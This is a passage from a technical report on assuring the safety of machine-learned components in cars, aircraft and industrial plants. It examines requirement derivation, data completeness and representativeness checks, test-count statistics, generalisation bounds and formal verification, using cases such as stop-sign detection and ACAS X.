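- SR3: the detected position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

SR2 can be read in two ways. It says that where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames, which is presumably what Hawkins intended. It could also mean that the probability of a false detection must not exceed 99 per cent, in which case a component that reported a nonexistent sign in 98 frames out of 100 would pass. Expert review should catch such a sentence, but this one appeared in a published model example.

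Even the stricter reading allows false detections in 1 per cent of frames, which is 1,080 an hour at 30 frames a second. The car can cope with them if they are scattered and the decision component waits for several detections of the same sign. An advertising board that looks like a stop sign would defeat this precaution, because the network would probably mistake it for one in many consecutive frames.

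### Where the permitted number of misses comes from

Hawkins's example and ISO/PAS 8800 both start from a safety target that other engineers have already set. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that nobody has set such a target for level 3 systems. BMW and its partners developed the framework and used it for BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

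ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptable risk down to the components, but it is vague about how. This matters less when a human is driving with assistance, because the driver can correct most failures. The permitted rate might then be one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can test on the road. At level 3, the driver can no longer be relied on to correct failures, so the permitted rates are far too low to test on the road.

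The framework fills the gap with a calculation for each hazardous scenario. For short events, the rate of injuries of a given severity is

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \, p_b \, p_c \, p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs per hour, $p_b$ the probability that the car then behaves dangerously, $p_c$ the probability that this leads to a collision, and $p_i$ the probability that the collision causes such an injury. In one example, with figures chosen for illustration, the vehicle ahead swerves around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, so $\lambda_s$ is 0.02. If the automated car does not react, it is certain to collide, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may contribute one fatal accident in a billion hours, then

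$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The car may fail to react once in two million encounters.

To demonstrate that directly, BMW would have needed about two million encounters without a failure. The framework instead divides the task among a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of them signal for braking. If the three were equally good and failed independently, each could miss about one obstacle in 2,450, which is a target that a team developing a camera network can work towards.

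The reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. In another of the framework's examples, the three sensors missed a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. The framework estimates the voting system's failure probability at $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, using about a hundredth of the data needed to test the complete system. But if heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate, and nine out of ten samples of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case. BMW's framework addresses such shared failures by modelling influences that affect several sensors, such as weather, and by training the three networks on independent data sets.

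### Misses per frame and misses per sign

Hawkins's SR1 has a similar problem, because successive frames are not independent. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car covers 80 metres in 5.3 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 160 frames. SR1 allows the network to miss the sign in 5 per cent of them, or eight frames per sign on average. If the frames were independent, the probability of missing a sign in all 160 would be $0.05^{160}$, or about $10^{-208}$.

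In reality, the frames show the same sign. A branch that hides it in one frame will still be there a thirtieth of a second later, and a faded sign is faded in all 160. In the extreme case, the network detects 95 per cent of signs in every frame and the other 5 per cent in none. This network meets SR1 exactly, but on a route with 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the car would miss five of them, which is five times the limit if the vehicle's target is one.

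SR1 also gives all frames the same weight, although the early ones matter more. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 37.5 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten until the car is 40 metres away, then detects it perfectly. It misses half the frames for a tenth of the signs, which is again 5 per cent of all frames. For those signs, the car has a sixth of a second to confirm the sign and start braking gently.

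A requirement that closed both gaps would have to count signs rather than frames. For example, the network might have to detect 99 per cent of signs, each in at least 10 of the 60 frames between 80 and 50 metres. Testing would cost more, because each sign would supply one test result instead of 160.

BMW's framework also avoids the fixed distance. It records how far away an obstacle is when each sensor detects it accurately enough, because a late detection may still reduce the collision speed. A pass-or-fail threshold would count that detection as a complete failure.

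### Pai's derivation for an aircraft

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, worked out the link between signs and images for a similar component. In Pai's example, a network on an aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots (about 15 metres per second) detects "No Entry" signs at the edge of restricted areas, so that the system can warn a distracted crew. According to Pai, EASA's guidance does not explain how to derive a model's required performance from a safety objective, and work on cars had not adequately answered this either.

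Aviation classes a malfunction of this warning as minor, which allows a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allots $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to signs that the learned component fails to detect. Pai halves this to account for the number of signs per flight and the flight length, which gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

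The next step is to find out how many images the component has to work with. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the aircraft then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which together use up 66 metres. Since detection starts at 85 metres at most, 19 metres or 1.2 seconds remain, and the component gets 12 images. Simple software after the network confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 contain a detection. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If $p$ is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

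$$P(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The formula gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, where the formula gives $5 \times 10^{-5}$. From the same two figures, Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent samples are needed to bound the generalisation gap.

The derivation shows why a network that misses a tenth of all images can be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. It also shows that the network's miss rate means little without the rule applied to its outputs. If the software required a detection in all 12 images, the same network would fail to confirm 72 per cent of signs. An earlier assessment of the same braking system used a cruder formula, requiring at least 5 detections out of 12 and allowing a miss rate of up to 0.19. In Pai's formula, those values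 give a failure probability of $4 \times 10^{-4}$, twice the objective.

Pai acknowledges that successive images from a moving aircraft are not independent, but argues that the requirements still meet the safety objective "by construction" and that assuming independence would cause problems only in verification, where developers must use realistic sequences. The advice on verification is sound, but the requirements may not meet the objective if errors cluster. A network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images has a miss rate of exactly 0.1 per image, as required, but leaves 10 per cent of signs unconfirmed, which is 500 times the objective.

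The limit on missed signs per taxi operation, which Pai also lists, is therefore the requirement that protects the aircraft. The limit per image is a useful design target, but meeting it does not prove that the aircraft is safe. Pai has not yet accounted for false detections and notes that the present requirements are too optimistic without them. Lowering the threshold from 6 detections to 5 makes missed signs rarer but false warnings more common, so setting the threshold requires analysing both.

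### From three requirements to one score

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) calls the translation of a goal such as object classification into low-level specifications a major open issue. Hawkins's solution for the stop signs is a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which is his first requirement for the model (MLR1).

Average precision combines recall, the share of real signs that the network finds, with precision, the share of reported signs that are real. As a developer lowers the network's threshold for reporting a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

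The score therefore reflects missed signs, false signs and position together, but it does not guarantee any of the three requirements separately. A network that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes MLR1, but its recall is below the 95 per cent in SR1. Hawkins asks the team to justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, and in this example 0.90 would fail that check.

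Position is harder still. Hawkins proposes to calculate distances from the video images and show that any box too inaccurate for the score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any box that violates the limit also counts as an error in the score, and this may well be false. Suppose that the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and that a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true one is at least 0.5, a common threshold. A box with half the area of the true one, centred inside it, would then count as correct, but the car would estimate that a sign 80 metres away was 113 metres away.

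MLR2 requires the network to achieve the same score in every condition on a list. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, sign obscuration and sign damage. Without MLR2, good results in sunshine could offset failures in fog.

A threshold that meets a target in one condition may miss it in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines this for lidar detectors that accept or reject each detection according to a threshold. The target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames. In some of the paper's recorded frames, a threshold carried over from other conditions accepted a wrong detection that a threshold chosen for the actual conditions would have rejected. In one of these frames, from the public KITTI data set, the "wrong" detection might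 have been a real object that nobody had labelled. Labelling errors of this kind limit how accurate a performance figure can be.

### From model requirements to 52,000 German images

Hawkins derives the data requirements from MLR1 and MLR2 and groups them under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The data set has about 52,000 camera images from German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic sign, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom. The team sets aside 20 per cent of each class for internal tests during development. The table lists the five requirements, how Hawkins checks them, and what remains open after each check.

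| Data requirement | Check in the example | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | Another camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the camera's position on the car matches |
| DR2: all signs in the images occur on UK roads | The team finds and removes images of signs that do not apply in the UK | UK signs that do not exist in Germany |
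| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the labellers, random samples of their work | How many labelling errors are acceptable |
| DR4: equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer of the speed limit signs | Whether the car needs to tell the wildlife signs apart |
| DR5: samples for every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Counts for the individual conditions, synthetic images to fill gaps | The combinations |

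Some of these checks lead the team to change the requirement to suit the data. DR4 requires equal numbers of each sign, but the wildlife signs are too rare, so the team merges several signs into one class. This may be safe, since a driver slows down for both deer and wild horses. But it is a decision about the car's behaviour, so the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle should be told.

For DR5, the six conditions in MLR2 allow $4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ combinations, so 52,000 images spread evenly would provide about 30 for each. But Hawkins wants the conditions represented for all classes of sign, and with 43 classes that makes 74,304 cases, more than there are images. Some of these cases are not viable, but the images from German roads will not be spread evenly across the rest.

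The check in the example is much weaker than the requirement, because it counts images for each level of rain, fog and glare separately. It finds too few images of heavy rain. The team then adds synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images. A person can judge whether the generated rain looks right, but it is harder to judge whether it affects the network the way real rain does.

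### Completeness and the number of combinations

EASA defines a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain of the learned component. That can hardly mean every combination of conditions, because eight conditions with five values each already give $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations. At ten images per combination, a team would need almost four million images, many of them showing situations that rarely occur.

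Covering only pairs of values, as EASA asks for model evaluation, leaves $28 \times 25 = 700$ combinations. A single image covers 28 of them, one for each pair of conditions, so at least 25 images are needed. The actual number is a few more, because 25 cases can cover all pairs for at most six conditions with five values each.

The number falls so far, from 390,625 to a few dozen, because a set that covers every pair of conditions need not cover every combination of three or more. Hawkins gives a dangerous example, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which experts in his case added to the verification data by hand. A set that covers every pair must contain fog in low light, a partly hidden sign in fog and a partly hidden sign in low light, but these can be three different images. If the network fails only when all three conditions coincide, the team may never see the failure.

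Covering a pair also takes only one image, which is far too few to measure an error rate. If a network must detect 95 per cent of signs in fog at night, one success there is almost no evidence that it meets the requirement. A team can use pairwise coverage to find which situations are absent from its data, but it still has to decide how many examples of each it needs.

### Representativeness and the missing thresholds

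A data set can cover every pair and still be unrepresentative if its proportions differ from those found in use. EASA lists statistical tests for this but no thresholds, so each developer has to decide how closely the proportions must match. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. It was designed for aircraft, but its statistics apply equally to cars.

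First, developers have to establish the target distribution of each condition. The best source is data from real operation, followed by simulation, then a physically plausible assumption such as a normal distribution, and then expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the condition as undefined and investigate further. A car maker probably has good figures for rain and night driving, but it may have to guess how many stop signs have a branch in front of them.

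The next step compares the data with the target. One of the tests that EASA names is the chi-squared test, which divides a condition into ranges and calculates

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - n p_i)^2}{n p_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $O_i$ the number in range $i$ and $p_i$ the share that should be there. Stefani and colleagues found the test unsuitable for large data sets. Suppose that 20 per cent of driving takes place at night, and 21 per cent of the images show night. With 1,000 images, $\chi^2$ is 0.6, far below the usual limit of 3.84, and the data pass. With 100,000 images and the same proportions, $\chi^2$ is 62.5 and the data fail. The larger set is no less representative. The test has simply become sensitive enough to detect a difference that nobody cares about.

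Stefani and colleagues therefore also use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends only on the proportions:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the target distribution and $Q$ is the distribution of the data. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and about 0.0003 for the night images. The paper suggests treating values below 0.05 as excellent, values up to 0.15 as good, and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. It describes these limits as engineering guidance with no regulatory force.

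The limits can fail to catch the absence of a rare condition. If 1 per cent of driving takes place in heavy rain and the data contain none, the formula would give infinity, so the method replaces the empty share with one in a million. The divergence is then about 0.08, which is rated "good", and the data set would pass with a short justification. Rare conditions have little weight in any average over ordinary operation, even if they account for many of the accidents.

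The procedure's second stage, a check for completeness, would catch this case. It follows the check for representativeness, and the order matters because developers correct a distribution by adding data, which changes which combinations are present. Both checks can still miss a combination that is underrepresented. The representativeness check examines each condition separately, so a data set can have the right share of night images and the right share of country roads but hardly any country roads at night. The completeness check would detect that pair's absence, but a handful of images would be enough to pass it.

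### What MLEAP found when it tried

The most extensive attempt to check data in this way is EASA's MLEAP project. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on it. Their final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), draws on more than 80 publications and tools for judging completeness and representativeness. The consortium tried some of the methods on small data sets and then on aviation tasks.

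Most of the later experiments involved detecting aircraft damage in photographs, a task much like Hawkins's. The photographs included 5,225 of dents but only 37 of lightning strikes. A commercial tool for finding faults in data flagged blurred images and near-duplicates. It also reported three labelling errors, but all three were false alarms. The consortium concluded that the tool had given no meaningful insight into the data's completeness or representativeness.

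Another method reduced each detected object to two numbers and plotted the data set as a cloud of points. The consortium then made 20 altered copies of each lightning strike and five of each dent. The cloud for lightning strikes filled out, which the report interprets as a probable gain in completeness. The cloud for dents changed shape, which might mean that the data had become less representative. The first interpretation is generous, because copies of a few dozen photographs cannot show kinds of lightning damage that nobody photographed.

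A third method recorded which parts of the network the test images activated. The result for lightning strikes hinted at "a good degree of representativeness", at least between the different parts of the data set, but the lightning test set contained only three images. A fourth method, which examined how the network separated the classes, was inconclusive.

The clearest result came from a different task, transcribing air traffic control speech. The recordings were labelled with the speaker's gender, accent and role. A search for rare combinations of these labels found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents, a gap that a team can act on. However, the method works only for labelled characteristics, and the aircraft photographs had few such labels.

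The report for EASA describes data quality management as an immature field. A consistent way to judge whether a data set matches the real phenomena "remains an open challenge". The consortium advises developers never to rely on a single method, and to combine checks before training with checks that use the trained model. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, also point out that a network needs many examples of a rare case to learn it, but adding them makes the data less like real operation. Hawkins handles this conflict by balancing the development data but not the verification data.

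Since no method can determine whether a data set is complete and representative, the consortium suggests that developers first be asked to document whether they ensured these properties, which method they used and why they chose it. Experts would then judge whether that was enough. Even this would be a change for driving data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* compared published data sets and tools with the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800, and rated several as only partly complete and representative because their documentation contained no quantified audits or coverage targets.

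## Verifying the learning process and the trained model

Because good data can still produce a bad model, the W-shaped process continues with checks on how the developers trained the model and how well it performs. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a page of guidance on safe machine learning, allows developers to show that a model meets its safety requirements either by testing it on data not used in training or by analysing the learned algorithm. Testing is by far the more common method, and the first users of EASA's process outside aviation relied on it.

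### Transferring liquefied gas to ships

According to Christensen and colleagues, those first users were engineers at the universities of Genoa and Messina. In *An approach towards the implementation of a reliable resilience model*, Vairo, Pettinato and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict trouble during the transfer of liquefied natural gas between a ship and a plant on shore. The gas flows through a loading arm at 600 cubic metres an hour, with a temperature of −162 °C and a pressure of 5 to 6 bar. The study deals with leaks from the connecting hose. Operators can keep the temperature constant by managing the gas that boils off, so the engineers chose to monitor pressure.

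The learned component is a hidden Markov model, which represents a system as always being in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Its transition probabilities describe how likely the system is to move from one state to another by the next reading, and depend only on the present state. Its output probabilities describe how likely each reading is in each state.

Vairo and colleagues defined three states by how much of its required capability the system delivers. As a first guess, they matched each state to a range of pressures, using the set points for the pressure alarm (6.8 bar) and the pressure block (8 bar):

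- State 1, full capability: below 6.8 bar.
- State 2, partial capability: 6.8 to 8 bar.
- State 3, no capability: 8 bar and above.

If somebody had recorded the true state at each reading, training would only require counting. Without such a record, the engineers used the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between guessing the states and adjusting the probabilities:

1. Start with a guess for all the probabilities, here based on the set points.
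2. For each reading, calculate how probable each state was at that time, given the readings before and after it.
3. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts, and use them to calculate new transition and output probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's fit to the data hardly improves, or until a fixed number of rounds is over.

Step 2 combines two quantities. The forward probability $\alpha_i(t)$ is the probability of seeing all the readings up to time $t$ and being in state $i$ at that time. The backward probability $\beta_i(t)$ is the probability of all the later readings if the system is in state $i$ at time $t$. The probability of state $i$, given all the readings, is then

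$$\gamma_i(t) = \frac{\alpha_i(t)\,\beta_i(t)}{\sum_j \alpha_j(t)\,\beta_j(t)}$$

In step 3, the new probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of readings in state 1. For example, if the expected numbers are 10 moves and 200 readings, the new probability is 0.05.

The algorithm can settle on a solution that no small adjustment improves, even when a much better one exists. Vairo and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the model small and starting from expert knowledge. They expect the finished model to resemble the first guess, so the set points still influence the result after training.

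The model forecasts by applying the transition probabilities repeatedly to the present state. The published data sample has a reading every five minutes, and the forecasts are for 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead. In the paper's example, the forecast is state 2 after 5 minutes and state 3 after 10. An operator who trusted this forecast could reduce the transfer rate in time.

### How good are the forecasts?

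The plant already has an alarm at 6.8 bar, so the model is useful only if it gives earlier warning. A test would have to measure how often a forecast preceded the alarm, by how many minutes, and how many forecasts were false. Vairo and colleagues describe cross-validation, training the model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. They report neither the size of the test set nor an error rate.

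The paper does print ten pairs of successive pressure observations with the model's predictions. In six pairs, the pressure stays in the same band, and the model predicts no change of state. In the other four, the pressure rises to the next band, but the model predicts the change in only two. In one of the two it misses, the pressure appears to have reached the highest band, a change that a pressure switch would have detected, but the model gives a 59 per cent probability of remaining in state 2.

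This lag may not be an error, since the states are hidden and a brief rise in pressure may just be noise. Only an independent record of the hose's condition could show whether the model was wrong, and the paper does not include one.

Another table gives present and predicted states for six parts of the installation, including the pump and the hose. The paper calls failure a "terminal state". If that means a failed part stays failed, the probability that a part has failed cannot fall as the forecast extends further ahead. But it falls for four of the six parts, including the hose, where it drops from 0.314 to 0.190. The table also lists an "updated failure probability" below 0.00002 for the hose, without explaining how this relates to the other two figures.

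The choice of states also has a gap. High pressure can damage a hose, so it makes sense as a warning, but the pressure normally drops once gas is escaping. Under the first guess, a leaking hose at 2 bar would be in state 1, with full capability.

Vairo and colleagues focused on three steps of the W, which they took from EASA's 2021 guidance. The table compares these steps with the full process.

| Step in EASA's process | What the gas-transfer case contains |
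|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | General requirements for a resilient plant, but no required accuracy or warning time |
| Data management | Not one of the three steps |
| Learning process management | Kept: reasons for the choice of model and algorithm, rules for stopping |
| Training | Explained in detail, though not as a separate step |
| Learning process verification | Kept as "learning process validation": cross-validation without published results |
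| Implementation | Not one of the three steps |
| Inference model verification and integration | Kept as a single step: no reported test on the plant's own computers |

The case shows that engineers in the process industry could use the W to organise their account of how they chose and trained a model. The model has three states and therefore only nine transition probabilities, so an expert can read them all. But the paper has no numerical requirements and almost no results to compare with them. Vairo and colleagues call for further validation on real cases and for engineers to define acceptable thresholds beforehand.

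### A network that imitates a known formula

*On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* (2024) describes a more direct attempt to meet EASA's objectives. In it, a neural network has the deliberately simple task of imitating the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model that gives the strength and direction of the Earth's magnetic field for any place and date.

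The task avoids most of the data problems that the stop-sign detector's developers had. The correct answer for any input comes from a formula, so the specification is complete. Developers can generate as many training examples as they like without labelling them by hand. The task has only a few inputs, such as latitude, longitude, altitude and date, and their ranges are easy to state.

Even so, the researchers found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and "currently very limited theoretical guarantees". They concluded that engineers should stay cautious about general recommendations for trustworthy machine learning in safety-critical systems. This is stronger evidence than a failure with a pedestrian detector would have been, because here the developers could not blame the data or a vague specification.

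The stability objective can be hard to define for such a task, because the correct output can itself change abruptly. Near a magnetic pole, travelling a few kilometres can turn the compass direction by 90 degrees. A network that reproduced this direction perfectly would look unstable there unless the requirement specified how large a change was acceptable at each place.

Weak guarantees can also require more computation. Suppose developers compare the network with the formula at every tenth of a degree of latitude and longitude, for 100 altitudes and 60 dates. That takes about 39 billion comparisons, which is feasible. To draw conclusions about the points in between, they also need a proven limit on how fast the network's error can change. If the limit they can prove is ten times higher than the true one, the points must be ten times closer together along each of the four inputs, which multiplies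 the number of comparisons by 10,000, to 390 trillion.

EASA's slides for the *MLEAP Project* (2023) put ways of demonstrating generalisation and robustness guarantees first among the three main challenges for the agency's guidance.

### How many tests a failure rate requires

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, and simple arithmetic limits what tests can show. If a component fails in a share $p$ of cases, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below $p$, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

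$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. To support a claim of a 0.001 failure rate, the developers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

A component also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A component with a true failure rate of 0.0001, ten times better than required, would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least one of the 3,000 tests.

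The gas-transfer model would have to correctly predict about 300 cases of overpressure, without missing any, to support a claim that it misses fewer than one in 100. Hours of normal operation would not count towards the 300 and would only help to show that false warnings are rare.

For failures per hour, the same reasoning gives a test time of three divided by the permitted rate. A permitted rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour requires 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand test vehicles running day and night would take 34 years. A million customers who each drive 300 hours a year would accumulate the same number of hours in one year, but only after the car is on sale.

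ISO 26262 sets a target of $10^{-8}$ per hour for random hardware failures at ASIL D. Engineers calculate whether a control unit meets it from the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from long experience with very many similar parts, and they take redundancy into account. They therefore don't have to run one unit for 34,000 years. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that the standard requires no estimate of failure probabilities for software. Anyone who demands $10^{-8}$ from a neural network is therefore asking for more than the standard requires of the conventional software beside it, although reviewers can at least read that software's code.

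### When conditions change

The rule of three over $p$ assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of situations as later use, and that the component does not change. Tests on successive video frames of the same stop sign are not independent.

The second assumption can fail even if every test was realistic. Suppose a detector misses 0.05 per cent of obstacles in clear weather and 2 per cent in fog. If 1 per cent of driving is in fog, its overall miss rate is about 0.07 per cent, which is within a limit of 0.1 per cent. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a region where fog is ten times as common, the miss rate rises to about 0.25 per cent, although the detector performs the same as before in each kind of weather.

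More tests with the old mix would not reveal this, because they would only measure the 0.07 per cent more precisely. A separate limit for each condition would help, as in Hawkins's second model requirement, but each condition would then need its own 3,000 tests, and conditions that nobody listed would remain untested.

The third assumption matters whenever developers improve the model. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in industry, includes a statistical method for software already in use. According to Kaindl and Kramer, developers might use it to show that software built for SIL 1 also qualifies for SIL 2 after enough successful operation. The method requires that the software stay exactly the same. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, so strictly speaking, the count of successful tests goes back to zero.

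Kaindl and Kramer suggest giving each classifier an "applicability domain", an idea from chemical risk assessment. The model may interpolate between known situations but not extrapolate beyond them, and the limits on its error rates apply only inside the domain. Outside it, the classifier should give no answer. This makes the statistical claim more credible, but it still requires a way to detect when the car has left the domain.

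### Generalisation bounds

EASA asks for bounds on the generalisation gap, which are meant to provide a guarantee without a separate test for every claim. Kaindl and Kramer wanted to build safety verification on such bounds. Developers would train a classifier, measure its errors in controlled experiments and calculate a bound. They would then use the result in the hazard analysis of the whole system and compare it with the tolerable hazard rate, a limit that railway engineers already use. If the bound was too high, they would add data and start again.

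The proposal would treat learned components more like hardware, for which calculating with probabilities is routine. Kaindl and Kramer also saw a difficulty, because the bounds assume that training and operational data follow the same distribution. Developers who add difficult cases to improve the model may break this assumption and invalidate the bound.

The larger difficulty is the size of the bounds. With the formula from EASA's guidance, even a small network with a VC dimension of 10,000 would need about 170 billion training examples to limit the generalisation gap to 0.001. A test set can provide the same guarantee for a finished network with about 1.8 million independent examples, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality:

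$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 1.8 \text{ million}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference between the measured error and the true error, and $\delta$ is the 5 per cent risk of being wrong. The two numbers differ so much because the first guarantee has to hold for every network that training might have produced, including very bad ones that happen to fit the training data, while the second has to hold only for the one network the developers tested.

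Researchers have found tighter bounds than the one based on the VC dimension. In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer wrote that practically useful bounds for deep learning were only just emerging. The best example they discussed was still orders of magnitude above the measured error, but it ranked different models in roughly the right order. Developers can use a bound like that to choose between candidate models, but not to show that the chosen model is safe enough.

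Six years later, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still describes bounds from statistical learning theory as too loose for large networks. The draft Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper splits the old objective for a numerical bound into one that applies before training and one that applies to the trained model. A large enough independent test set can help with the second, within the limits of the arithmetic above. Developers of large networks still have no adequate method for the first, and they cannot currently meet it with these bounds.

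### Proofs about trained networks

Formal verification covers inputs that nobody has tested. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that should hold throughout it. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, the property might be that the system gives no warning if the other aircraft is far away and flying in the opposite direction. A program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample.

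Many networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum of their inputs, pass it on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of zero and positive outputs, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex, a verification program from 2017, was the first designed for deep networks, and it avoids examining most of these combinations. Its developers used it to check ten properties of early collision avoidance networks. According to Christensen and colleagues, the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

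Faster methods calculate the range of values that each unit can take, but the ranges are often too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, a program that uses only the range of each term calculates that $x - x$ lies between −1 and 1, when it is always 0. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the program can neither prove nor refute the property. DeepPoly, a later tool, reduces the problem by also tracking how the values of different units are related.

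Engineers can combine the two approaches. In an earlier study that Christensen and colleagues summarise, researchers divided the inputs of a simplified collision avoidance problem into 304,000 boxes. They ran DeepPoly on every box, and used Reluplex and another exact solver only on those it left undecided. A 2023 comparison of verification methods for the same kind of system found that no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

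EASA also worked with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace to examine what formal methods could contribute to its process. *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that these methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key objectives. The report argues from theory and does not recommend particular tools.

Of these three, compliance with intended behaviour is the hardest to prove for a camera, because it requires a mathematical description of that behaviour. For a pedestrian detector, engineers can usually prove only that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the detector's answer. This is useful against some attacks, but a network that overlooks a child in an image and in every slight variation of it is still stable. Kaindl and Kramer criticised two well-known papers on "safety verification" of neural networks for dealing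 only with this kind of robustness.

### Checking every input

For some small problems, a computer can check every permitted input. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified versions of ACAS X, a future collision avoidance system for aircraft. One gives horizontal advice, such as "strong left", and the other tells the pilot to climb or descend. For both, engineers have calculated the correct advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Such a table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer has only about 512 MB.

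The researchers trained small networks to imitate the table, then ran them on every input in it. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the correct advice in a second, much smaller table. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a safety net.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
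|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Inputs on which the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections in the small table | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On these inputs, the combined system always agrees with the original table, so its generalisation gap is zero and needs no statistical estimate. A worse network would add corrections to the small table but would not make the system less correct. For the vertical system, that table already takes up 99.4 per cent of the memory.

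The guarantee applies to the points in the table, but real flight situations can also fall between them. The safety net rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolate between several points. Near the boundary between "climb" and "descend", the two methods may give different advice, and the check does not show that the rounded version avoids collisions as well as the interpolated one. The earlier study with boxes covered the space between points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single time to closest approach.

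The real ACAS X is also much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that its horizontal version would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in theirs. Even a perfect copy of the table repeats any mistakes in it, so engineers still have to validate the advice itself.

Outside aviation, the method would suit a component that replaces a large table or a slow calculation, if the component has few inputs and developers can reduce them to a manageable number of values. It would not work for the camera on a train. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

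A computer could easily run the gas-transfer model on every possible input. If the pressure lies between 0 and 10 bar and the sensor measures it to the nearest hundredth of a bar, there are about a billion possible sequences of three readings. But the developers would still need to know the correct forecast for each sequence, and no table or formula provides it.

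## Integrity levels and monitors for learned components

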